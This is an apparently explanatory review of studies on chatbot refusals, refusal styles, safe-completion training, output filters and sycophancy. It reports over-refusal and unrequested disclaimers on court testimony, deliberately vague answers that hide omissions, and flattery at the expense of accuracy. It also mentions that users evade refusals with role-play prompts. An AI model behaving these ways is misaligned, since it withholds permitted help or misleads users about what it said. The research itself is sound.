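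Close matches are scarce, though. Kireyev found only 61 such pairs for Vicuna-13b, which is too few for a precise estimate. His main method therefore uses every conversation with at least a slight sign of risk, according to OpenAI's moderation classifier. It makes two predictions from the content of each prompt:

- e, the chance that the model refuses
- m, the chance that the user would continue if the model answered

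With Y = 1 if the user actually continued and Y = 0 otherwise, each conversation then contributes

refused: Y − m

answered: −e / (1 − e) · (Y − m)

The estimate is the sum of all contributions divided by the number of refused conversations. The first line compares what a refused user did with what they would probably have done after an answer. The second line corrects errors in m, giving the most weight to prompts the model often refuses.

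Kireyev illustrates this with a request for an episode of *Encanto*, a children's film, in which one character hypnotizes her cousin into acting like a dog. Ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo began with this prompt. The model refused nine times and answered once. In one of the refused conversations, m was 0.293 and the user left, so the contribution is −0.293. In the answered conversation, e was 0.497, m was 0.371, and the user also left. The contribution is +0.367, because the user's leaving suggests that m was too high for prompts of this kind. (The two values of m differ because the method makes each prediction using only other parts of the data.) Over all 36,410 conversations with this model, the result is a loss of 13.4 percentage points.

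### How many users a refusal drives away

Kireyev made 19 estimates, each for one model in one collection of conversations, and judged 13 precise enough to interpret. The "ordinary" and "enriched" samples both come from the free chatbot, but he built the enriched sample from risky prompts only.

| Model | Period of the logs | Effect of a refusal on continuing (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
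| GPT-4, March 2023 version (enriched) | Apr–Jun 2023 | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 version (enriched) | Nov 2023–Mar 2024 | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | Apr–Aug 2023 | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 version (enriched) | Jan–May 2024 | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o (ordinary) | Aug–Oct 2024 | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | Apr–Aug 2023 | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
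| GPT-4o-mini (enriched) | Aug 2024–Apr 2025 | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | Apr–Aug 2023 | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o (enriched) | Aug–Nov 2024 | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini (ordinary) | Aug 2024–Apr 2025 | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini (enriched) | Apr–Jul 2025 | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b, without chat training | Apr–Aug 2023 | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (enriched) | Jun 2023–Feb 2024 | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

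In seven of the 13 cases, a refusal lowered the score by about 3 to 17 points. The other six show no clear effect, but not all of them are evidence that refusals are harmless. GPT-4o-mini's interval in the enriched sample includes a loss of 11 points, so that result is inconclusive.

The losses are larger than they look, because most users of these sites wrote only one message anyway. Kireyev's figures imply that about 34% of the users whom the March 2023 GPT-4 refused would have continued after an answer. About 17% continued after the refusal, which is half as many. For GPT-4o in the enriched sample, the share fell from about 10% to 7%. For GPT-4.1-mini, fewer than 2% would have continued even after an answer, so refusals could reduce the number very little.

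With GPT-4o, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 7.6 points in the ordinary sample and 2.9 in the enriched one. Kireyev concludes that the effect depends partly on who is using the model. That must be right, but the losses are closer when measured, as before, as a share of the users who would have continued, at about 42% and 29%.

The raw numbers for Koala-13b, another open chatbot from 2023, are misleading. Users it refused were 21 points less likely to continue than its other users, but after the adjustment the gap was 3 points, and the true effect could be zero. Koala mostly refused risky prompts, and people who write those tend to leave early whatever the response. However, Kireyev found a loss of 10.6 points for Koala when he compared only closely matched prompts. The two methods usually differed much less, by a median of 1.2 points.

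These estimates all assume that nothing outside the prompt's content and risk score affects both the refusal and the user's decision. A phrase typical of people trying to trick the model might affect both, for example. Kireyev calculated that, to overturn the result, such a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal in six of the 13 cases. When he relabelled the refusals with a different classifier, six of the seven clear losses remained clear, while Vicuna-13b's shrank from 7.1 points to 1.8.

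The method also needs a model that sometimes refuses and sometimes answers similar prompts. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts, many of them so predictably that there were few comparable answers, so Kireyev had to leave it out of the main results. The estimates are therefore most informative about borderline prompts and least informative about the strictest models.

### Continuing in order to try again

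In GPT-3.5 Turbo's result, refusals seem to make people stay, perhaps because many were still trying to get what the model had refused. Kireyev had an AI judge classify their second messages. In 78% of the messages that contained text, the user repeated the refused request or tried to get around the refusal, for instance by telling the model to play a character without rules. The remaining messages, 41% of the total, were empty. An empty message prompts the model to respond again, and in a spot check the model often gave the content it had just refused.

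These users wanted the refused answer and had found an easy way to get it. When Kireyev matched only conversations from different users, the gain fell from 7 points to 1.9, which could be chance. So the apparent gain seems to come from a group of people who sent the same prompts many times.

Retrying was common with the other models too.

| Second message (those with text, all 13 cases) | After a refusal | After an answer |
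|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | 58% | 83% |
| Tries to get around the model's rules | 20% | 7% |
| Complains | 8% | 1% |
| Starts a new topic | 10% | 8% |

Repeating a request is usually harmless after an answer, as when a user asks for a shorter version, but after a refusal it means the user still hasn't got what they came for. Kireyev's estimates count an annoyed user who argues with the chatbot as retained, so he regards the estimates as a lower limit on how much refusals reduce satisfied use.

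An error in the other direction is also possible, because a user who closes the refused conversation and pastes the same prompt into a new one counts as having left. In the three largest samples, at least 77% of the matched pairs came from the same internet address, so many people evidently did submit a prompt more than once. These logs also show only whether users left a conversation, which is a much smaller loss to a developer than users leaving the product.

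### Choosing another model

People who dislike refusals can also take their risky requests elsewhere. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, studied this using votes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. They fitted a discrete choice model, which assigns a value to each option and predicts how often people will choose it. The Bradley–Terry formula is a simple example with two options. Their model covers whether users write a risky prompt at all and which language model's response they choose as best, given that a model may refuse.

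They found that proprietary models gave better responses and had larger market shares than open-source ones, but refused more often. Weaker open-source models can therefore win users with risky prompts by answering them. If every developer had to follow the same moderation policy, open-source models would lose this advantage, and the market could become more concentrated among proprietary developers.

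A strict filter may not prevent the harmful response, since the user may switch to a model with fewer safeguards. It is uncertain how many users would switch, because Arena visitors vote on anonymous responses and don't have to move their work or pay for a subscription.

### Replika's restriction in 2023

Evidence about what happens over months is scarce. The best-known case is Replika, an app whose users create a chatbot companion. In early February 2023, the company removed erotic role play. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a man who had been in a romantic and sexual relationship with his chatbot for three years, and had "married" it in the app, when one day it began to rebuff him.

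De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, used the change as a natural experiment on emotional bonds with chatbots. They describe the problem as "identity discontinuity", meaning that a companion may seem to be a different one after an update. This problem arises when a filter changes the behaviour of a chatbot that somebody has known for years, but hardly arises when a search assistant refuses a single request.

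Users also complained about how the company handled the change. In an open letter quoted by Vice, one user called the company's statements about safety "boilerplate" and impersonal. But Vice had reported a month earlier that many users were getting sexual messages they hadn't asked for and found disturbing. Those users might well have welcomed a restriction.

The Replika case shows that a content restriction can deeply upset attached users, but it doesn't show how people would react to a chatbot that had never been rude. The restricted content was erotic, not insulting or dangerous, and the company took away something that users already had and some had paid for.

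### How often do current models refuse harmless requests?

Most of the models in these studies are old. Pasch's paper first appeared in January 2025, so its votes are from 2024 or earlier, and Kireyev's newest logs end in July 2025. Refusals can also change without notice. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracked how often GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek declined to repeat texts on more than 400 social issues, and could detect policy changes the companies had not announced.

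Over-refusal, or declining a harmless request, seems to have become rare in ordinary conversation, at least in one developer's own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter safeguards on Fable, says the model "rarely over-refused" harmless requests on sensitive topics. Anthropic reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, and in June that the rates for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were very low.

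The results are less favourable in cybersecurity, where the same question can come from an attacker or a defender. Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic found that it also refused more harmless ones. Fable 5.1 has separate classifiers that block risky exchanges about biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic expects them to block some harmless uses too, although fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. These classifiers are in effect output filters, so a low refusal rate for the model alone can understate how often users are blocked.

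There is little public information on how often that happens. *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, a secondary source from The Executive Brief, reports that Fable 5's safeguards act in under 5% of sessions. Despite the headline, this figure appears to include correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. The site also reports that the system quietly passes a blocked prompt to an Opus model. The user may then get an answer from a model they didn't choose, and a count of refusals would miss the block.

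## Which ways of declining a request do users accept?

Users dislike refusals, but they dislike some much more than others. Among different ways of withholding information, people rate a bare "I can't help with that" lowest and a vague answer highest. The vague answer may rate well partly because people don't realize that the chatbot is withholding anything.

### Five answers to one question

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how restaurants hide cash sales from the tax office. The user may want to hide sales, or may be about to buy a restaurant and want to check the seller's books. The chatbot can't tell which, and it has at least five ways to respond.

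| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't help with that." |
| Refusal with a reason | "I can't help with that, because the details could be used for tax fraud." |
| Redirection | "I can't explain how it's done, but I can explain how to keep proper cash records." |
| Partial compliance | "Restaurants record cash in different ways, and the books don't always match the takings." |
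| Full compliance | A list of the common methods and the traces each one leaves in the accounts |

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng and colleagues tested these five strategies on 480 people in the United States. Each participant asked chatbots eight questions, covering dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. The questions looked harmless, and the researchers told participants what motive to imagine. For "How do vaccines work?", a participant might imagine being a medical student, or someone writing a speech that falsely claims vaccines are harmful. GPT-4o had written all the responses in advance.

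Some participants received full answers when their motive was harmless and one of the other four strategies when it was malicious. For the rest, this was reversed. Each participant therefore saw four full answers and one example of each of the other strategies, and rated every response on scales from 1 to 7, for a total of 3,840 rated responses. The averages below follow from the paper's regression coefficients.

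| Response | Satisfaction, harmless motive | Satisfaction, malicious motive | Ethical appropriateness, harmless motive | Ethical appropriateness, malicious motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

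People liked full compliance best whatever their motive. Partial compliance lowered satisfaction by 1.4 points on average, compared with 3.5 for a direct refusal. It also had less than half the negative effect of a direct refusal on every other scale, including helpfulness, frustration and willingness to use the chatbot again.

On average, people were equally satisfied with partial compliance whether their motive was malicious or harmless, and more satisfied with the other three strategies when it was malicious. These averages don't support Zheng and colleagues' claim that people with a malicious motive reacted more negatively to refusals. The claim is based on a regression with separate terms for the strategy, the motive and whether the response suited the motive. The strategy and motive already determine whether the response suited the motive, so only the sums of these terms can be interpreted.

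People preferred full compliance even when they were pretending to be malicious, but the questions were mild (one was about the benefits of a balanced diet) and the researchers had screened the responses for harmful content. The person planning a dishonest speech got an accurate explanation of how vaccines work, which seems unobjectionable. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how people would judge a chatbot that gave real help with a crime.

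The role-play is another weakness, because a participant pretending to be a fraudster has nothing to gain from the answer and the researchers couldn't check whether people stayed in their roles. If many of them ignored the motive and judged the response as themselves, the motive would appear to matter less than it does. All the participants were also online workers in the US, so people elsewhere might rank the strategies differently.

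### Do people notice what is missing?

Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance to protect people without annoying them. They define this as a response that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", with no mention that anything was left out. People might like such responses because they find general information useful, or because they don't notice that the chatbot declined.

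When rating how far the chatbot had complied, participants put partial compliance 1.3 points below full compliance and a direct refusal 4.2 points below. They also rated how transparent each response seemed about what it disclosed, giving partial compliance 4.41 and a refusal with a reason 4.25. They therefore found a response with hidden omissions about as transparent as one in which the omissions were stated and explained. Many of them presumably took the vague answer for an honest attempt to answer.

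Redirection openly declines and then offers related information, and its average satisfaction score was 1.3 points lower than that of partial compliance. This could be because people dislike being told no, or because the information was about something else. To separate the two, researchers could keep the information the same and add one sentence:

- "Hidden sales often show up as food purchases that are too large for the reported income."
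- "Hidden sales often show up as food purchases that are too large for the reported income. I've left out the methods themselves, because they would also help someone commit fraud."

If people rated partial compliance about the same when the response disclosed the omission, developers could disclose it and keep the benefit. A much lower rating would mean that the appeal of partial compliance depends on concealing what was left out.

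The extra sentence lets the person buying the restaurant know to ask an accountant. Without it, they may think they've heard everything the chatbot knows and go ahead with the purchase. Participants rated each response immediately and had no books to check, so their ratings can't reflect this difference. They also couldn't ask a follow-up question. A real user who asked for details and got another vague answer might suspect the chatbot of evading the question and like it less than one that had refused openly. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) similarly argues for studying refusals over whole conversations, in the context of mental health support.

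There is separate evidence that people can be more satisfied with a response that serves them worse. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 responses to general-knowledge questions. Some responses were correct and some were deliberately false. Most groups also saw technical refusals, such as "I'm unable to answer that question". Participants rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones, but were still more satisfied with the false answers than with the refusals.

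Participants judged the answers of a chatbot that sometimes refused for lack of knowledge to be no more accurate than those of a chatbot that never refused. This result may not apply when a chatbot withholds information about fraud. Still, it suggests that developers who choose a way of declining based only on user satisfaction will tend to choose one that looks like an answer.

### Why models seldom give the vague answer

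Zheng and colleagues also tested how nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, respond without special instructions. They gave the models the study's 45 neutral questions and 440 harmful-looking requests from another dataset, then used GPT-4o to sort the responses into the five strategies. The models used partial compliance less often than the other ways of declining, including when the request came with a malicious motive.

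Reward models offer one explanation. The researchers had five reward models and GPT-4o, acting as an AI judge, score all five strategies. Partial compliance, which participants had rated highest, often came last. Several of the six models ranked a direct refusal first when the motive was malicious, although participants had liked it least. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to avoid partial compliance.

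The scores also varied a lot between reward models. For the harmful-looking requests, two reward models ranked full compliance first regardless of motive, while the others ranked it lower. A developer's choice of reward model could therefore change how often the finished chatbot refuses.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that reward models undervalue partial compliance. That criticism may be too harsh. Reward models learn mostly from comparisons, where it is easy to see what a vague answer leaves out when it appears next to a complete one. The participants in this study rated one response at a time. If a request is harmful, annotators may also prefer a clear refusal because their instructions tell them to. A low score for a deliberately vague answer could therefore accurately predict how people choose between two responses, even though they are fairly satisfied with the vague one on its own.

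### Does it help to give a reason?

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of refusal in two studies, one on technical limitations and the other on policy restrictions. Participants found brief refusals without explanation the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style, which steers the user towards something else.

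In *Let Them Down Easy!*, adding a reason to a refusal raised satisfaction by about 0.8 points and perceived transparency by 1.5. However, Nahar and colleagues varied how often a chatbot refused and whether it gave a reason, such as conflicting information, and found that reasons increased satisfaction only when refusals were infrequent, perhaps because repeated reasons start to sound like excuses. People with a strong need for definite answers gave lower overall evaluations to chatbots that refused.

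The kind of reason may matter too. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and had GPT-5.5 classify the responses, after checking its labels against their own on 100 examples. The models declined 77% of the time, for the following reasons:

| Reason given | Example | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics, harm or law | "Hiding sales is tax fraud." | 70% |
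| None | "I can't help with that." | 23% |
| The developer's policy | "My guidelines don't allow this." | 6% |
| Lack of ability | "I don't have access to that information." | 1% |

The bare refusals came mostly from three older models, including GPT-4o. Li and colleagues argue that giving an ethical reason blames the user, whereas giving a policy reason blames the developer's rules. They also found that models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the share had fallen to 4% or less at both OpenAI and Anthropic. An apology may not change much anyway. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, describes how chatbots regulate users' moral values despite opening their refusals with an apology.

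The 70% figure probably overstates how often models blame the user, because the category of ethical reasons is broad. It includes statements like "The details could be used for tax fraud", which don't accuse the user of anything. The study also used only harmful prompts, so some criticism may have been deserved. Someone with a legitimate request, such as a buyer checking a seller's books, has more reason to be offended by a lecture on tax fraud.

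Refusals about self-harm are the most worrying, because about 40% of them still described the request as wrong, though the person asking may already feel ashamed. Expressions of concern can also backfire. When a user asked how to paralyze someone with a knife, one model recommended a mental health professional, which Li and colleagues read as a hidden judgement about the user. But they didn't ask users how these refusals felt. To find out, someone would have to compare how people react to the same refusal when it gives an ethical reason and when it gives a policy reason.

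### Rewarding the most helpful safe response

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes safe-completion training, which OpenAI adopted to give its models a reason to do more than refuse. OpenAI's earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend, and this made them sensitive to wording. For example, o3 gave full technical details when asked in neutral terms how to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance, but refused a request for the same details that began "Tell me how to".

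Safe-completion training judges the response instead of the user. The model first imitates examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

r = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness can be direct, meaning that the response does what the user asked, or indirect, meaning that it offers useful alternatives or a clear, well-reasoned refusal. Here are some invented scores for the question about hidden cash sales.

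| Response | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step methods | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with a reason and an offer to explain cash records | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Signs of hidden sales, without the methods | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| The same signs plus one borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

If the penalty is subtracted from the reward, a sufficiently helpful response can make up for a serious violation. Multiplication prevents this, because a response with s = 0 gets no reward however helpful it is. It also gives the model little incentive to refuse flatly. But the last row shows that a mild violation can still increase the reward if it makes the response helpful enough.

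In a safe completion, the model can state what it is leaving out. In OpenAI's example, GPT-5 listed the details it wouldn't give, explained why, and suggested safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet. That is much more open than the partial compliance in *Let Them Down Easy!*. The middle option, general guidance, doesn't clearly require the model to say what it has omitted, so some safe completions may leave out details without telling the user, as that partial compliance did. A more recent method, *ALTSTEER* (2026), avoids this by keeping the explicit refusal and adding an explanation and constructive alternatives.

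Yuan and colleagues showed reviewers two responses to each of 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, without naming the models. Three to five people judged each pair. One comparison used two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, and the other used o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

| Comparison | Measure | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental models | Rated safe | 87% | 90% |
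| Experimental models | Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness judgements were ties. The experimental pair is better evidence because GPT-5 is also more capable than o3. Excluding ties, reviewers found the safe completion more helpful about 64% of the time, with no apparent loss of safety. They also chose it more often when asked which response better balanced helpfulness and safety. That question comes close to measuring overall preference, but reviewers were told what to weigh and were judging answers to other people's requests.

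OpenAI's automatic scores are less convincing. Safe-completion training raised helpfulness scores on malicious prompts by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. But under the grading instructions, a flat refusal scores 1 and a response that offers safety advice instead scores 2, so a model could gain a point just by adding such advice.

OpenAI designed the method, trained the models and organized the review, so it would be valuable for outsiders to repeat the study. Li and colleagues partly checked the models' behaviour, though not people's preferences. They found that OpenAI's refusals became more redirective between GPT-4o and GPT-5.3, as one would expect from safe-completion training. The refusals also became more judgemental, which Yuan and colleagues didn't ask reviewers about separately.

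### Blocking or rewriting a finished response

An output filter faces a similar choice between replacing a flagged response with a standard message and rewriting it. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, compared these options in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*. They used two measures:

- Usefulness: the share of prompts for which the user sees a response that is relevant and not harmful.
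- Harmful exposure: the share of prompts for which the user sees a harmful response.

Annotators wrote 1,250 prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, ranging from safe to severe. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered them, and Microsoft's own moderation service acted as the filter. People then labelled the results.

| What the system does | Usefulness | Harmful exposure |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.0% | 3.68% |
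| Blocks flagged prompts | 47.8% | 1.28% |
| Blocks flagged responses | 85.7% | 2.40% |
| Blocks flagged prompts and responses | 45.8% | 0.96% |
| Rewrites flagged responses | 95.0% | 2.40% |

Filtering the prompts blocked many that the model could have handled safely. Filtering the responses blocked far fewer conversations, but people considered only 16 of the 120 flagged responses harmful. The filter also missed another 30 harmful ones. Rewriting made no difference to those 30, so exposure to harmful responses stayed at 2.40%.

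In the rewriting system, a small model wrote a new response, which the filter then checked. Only three responses were still blocked, and people labelled the other 117 rewrites safe and relevant. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern with 5,654 prompts from a public dataset, where rewriting raised usefulness from 92.6% to 96.0%, although AI judges did the labelling. The first set contained many more harmful prompts than ordinary traffic would, so the benefits and drawbacks of filtering should be smaller in practice.

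The "usefulness" measure is broader than its name suggests, because it includes refusals that refer to the user's request. Of the 109 rewrites that the researchers examined, 72 were such refusals and only 37 gave a substantive answer. Much of the gain therefore came from replacing a standard message with a more specific refusal. Users probably prefer the specific refusals, given how much they dislike brief ones without a reason, but the researchers did not ask them.

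It's also unclear whether users would prefer the rewrite to the original response. Most of the flagged responses were harmless, and rewriting shortened them. Responses that stayed substantive went from 382 to 248 words on average, and those that became refusals went from 326 to 61. A shorter response isn't always worse, but some rewrites on topics close to self-harm left out information about where to get help in a crisis. The usefulness score doesn't measure that loss, since a response can be harmless and relevant without that information.

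## Can a model criticise and disagree honestly without being toxic?

A polite rewrite of a criticism may leave out the verdict, and a toxicity score does not detect this because the omission adds no rude words.

### Four answers to a café plan

Suppose someone about to put their savings into a café asks a chatbot what it thinks of their plan. The plan forecasts sales of €5,000 a month, and the rent is €6,000. Here are four possible answers, with invented toxicity scores.

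| Kind of answer | Example | Toxicity | Mentions the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and civil | "I'd advise against this. The rent alone is €1,000 a month more than your forecast sales." | 0.06 | yes |
| Honest and insulting | "Only a fool would do this. The rent alone is €1,000 a month more than your forecast sales." | 0.65 | yes |
| Flattering | "What a wonderful idea! You've put your heart into this, and customers will notice." | 0.02 | no |
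| Evasive | "Opening a café is a big step, with many factors to weigh up." | 0.02 | no |

The toxicity score is much higher for the insulting answer than for the other three, which score about the same. A toxicity penalty can therefore move a model from insulting honesty to civil honesty, as in the earlier lease calculation, but it can't make civil honesty beat flattery. Suppose people slightly prefer the flattering answer, giving it a preference score of 1.8 and the civil answer 1.5. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, the scores become 1.78 and 1.44. With λ = 5, they become 1.70 and 1.20. The gap grows because honest criticism shares a few words with abuse, while flattery shares none.

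To reverse the order, the developer has to reward something else, for example by adding a bonus μ to every answer that mentions the loss. With λ = 1, the civil answer scores higher than the flattering one once μ exceeds 0.34, and the insulting answer still scores lower than the civil one unless people like the insulting answer much better. But somebody has to judge which answers deserve the bonus. That's easy when the flaw is that one number is larger than another, and much harder when the user asks about a poem or a quarrel with a sister.

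### When an insult can go without loss

"Only a fool would do this" conveys how bad the plan is, but "I'd advise against this" conveys most of that too. A useful test is whether a reader of the polite version would learn everything about the plan that a reader of the rude version would, and here they would.

Some toxic texts cannot be made non-toxic without changing their meaning. Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, call these texts non-detoxifiable. "People like you shouldn't be allowed to vote" is an example, because any polite replacement would express a different opinion.

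Their system, DetoxLLM, handles such texts in three steps:

1. A language model explains why the text is toxic.
2. Using that explanation, the same model writes a non-toxic version.
3. A second model, the paraphrase detector, compares the two versions and warns the user if the meaning seems to have changed.

Khondaker and colleagues trained the rewriting model on posts from Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter, which ChatGPT had paired with toxic or non-toxic counterparts. They also tested it on posts from other platforms. In the table, toxicity is based on a classifier's label for each output, and similarity to the original is scored out of 100.

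| System | Non-toxic outputs | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox, an earlier model trained on human rewrites | 67.9% | 82.2 |
| Llama 2 trained on the same human rewrites | 73.2% | 84.5 |
| DetoxLLM | 95.9% | 58.1 |
| Llama 2 as an ordinary chatbot | 97.9% | 20.5 |

The ordinary chatbot got the best toxicity score because it often refused the task and apologized for the inappropriate language instead. DetoxLLM does the task, but it changes the text much more than systems trained on human rewrites. Khondaker and colleagues accept this because they consider removing toxicity more important than avoiding a few alterations. That may be right for a forum that wants to publish a cleaned-up comment, but it's a poor rule for advice, because the rewrite could alter a warning, such as one about the rent.

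Four people rated outputs for 200 posts. When the toxicity was removable, they gave DetoxLLM one of the top two grades about 67% of the time, compared with 41% for ParaDetox. About a third of these DetoxLLM rewrites still got a lower grade, so the warning is a sensible addition, provided the detector works.

DetoxLLM's detector was right 82.7% of the time, and a general-purpose detector 79.3%. But the test was flawed, because people wrote the polite versions of the detoxifiable texts, while DetoxLLM's own model wrote those of the non-detoxifiable ones. A detector could score well by recognizing whether a person or the model wrote the rewrite, without comparing meanings.

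### Quotation, satire and severe verdicts

When a rewrite would change a text's meaning, what a chatbot should do with the text depends on that meaning and on the task. The developer may be happy to lose contempt for the reader, but some tasks require harsh words.

Quotation is the clearest case of honest writing that can look toxic. Suppose a customer complains that a waiter called her "a stupid cow", and the café's owner asks a chatbot to summarize the complaint. A summary that mentions only "impolite language" omits the fact the owner has to act on. A summary that quotes the insult is only reporting it, but a classifier that scores the words alone can't distinguish reporting an insult from insulting someone.

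Satire depends on harshness in another way, because it works by exaggeration. If a filter tones down a sketch that exaggerates a landlord's greed, only a mild complaint about rent is left. A polite sketch fails a user who asks for ridicule, even if every sentence in it is fair. A model may still have good reasons to refuse some satire, such as a sketch meant to humiliate a neighbour, but those reasons depend on the target rather than the number of rude words.

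Softening a severe verdict risks changing how severe it sounds. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) repeats an experiment in which a speaker comments on someone's performance, whose true quality is between zero and three hearts. In the original experiment, people who had to give negative feedback often used negation, such as "wasn't terrible" instead of "bad". This is kind, and a listener who knows the convention can work out what it means, but "wasn't terrible" is literally true of both a mediocre performance and a brilliant one.

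"Your plan isn't perfect" is true of almost every business plan, including good ones. An experienced restaurateur might hear a warning in it, but someone opening their first café, who needs the warning most, probably wouldn't. A civil answer can be gentle about the person and still make the verdict clear: "You've done careful work on the menu, but at this rent the café will lose money every month."

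### Testimony in a criminal court

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court lets its staff use language models to draft translations and summaries. Its criminal cases include detailed accounts of violence and sexual abuse, which the staff want the model to convey faithfully and without comment.

Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, tested whether models do so. They searched more than 15,000 public rulings for passages with violent, sexual or obscene words and found 648. Three AI models compared the passages for severity, and the researchers kept the 100 most severe. They translated these so that all 100 were available in German, French, Italian and English, then combined them with different instructions to make 5,200 prompts. Each model tested answered every prompt three times.

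Three AI judges then decided by majority whether the model had refused, and whether it had added a disclaimer about the sensitive content.

| Model | Refused to summarize | Refused to translate | Disclaimer on summary | Disclaimer on translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
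| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |

Gemma almost never refused, but it added a disclaimer to more than a quarter of its translations, which a count of refusals would miss. In one example, a model began its summary of a ruling by calling the events "a horrific act of sexual abuse". The ruling doesn't contain that description, though most people would agree with it, and the reader's job is to assess the evidence. Wuhrmann and colleagues say that such comments distract court staff and may look like attempts to influence them.

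The results also depend on factors unrelated to the content. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% of those into German. Gemma added disclaimers to 41.2% of its translations into English and to between 20% and 23% of those into other languages. The two models that refused requests did so more often when the instruction was in the same language as the passage. About 27% of the variation was random, so a clerk who repeats a request may get a different result.

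Qwen's zeros show that a model can process this material without refusing or commenting, but not that its translations are faithful, because a model could also quietly soften the testimony. Wuhrmann and colleagues tried to measure this softening but left it out because their AI judges couldn't score it consistently. Softening may be the more serious failure, since a clerk will notice a refusal or a disclaimer but would have to check the original to notice that "beat" had become "had an altercation with".

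The rates also come from the most severe passages the researchers could find, most of them machine-translated. Refusals are presumably rarer in the court's ordinary work.

### Do people like being agreed with?

The flattering answer's higher preference score in the café example was an assumption, but a good deal of evidence supports it. Researchers call the underlying behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy.

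In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that chatbots praised a text more when users said they liked it, and gave up correct answers when users questioned them. In data that developers had used to train reward models, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people chose. The chatbots in that study are now old, but later experiments measured sycophancy's effect on users directly.

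Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about conflicts between people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. On general advice questions, human advisers endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the 11 models tested did so 48 percentage points more often on average. The researchers also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had said yes. The models sided with the user in 51% of these cases. The rate ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

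Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested how such advice affects people. In two, participants imagined being the person whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or criticized them. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that the critical chatbot had instructions to stay polite, so this comes close to comparing flattery with civil honesty.

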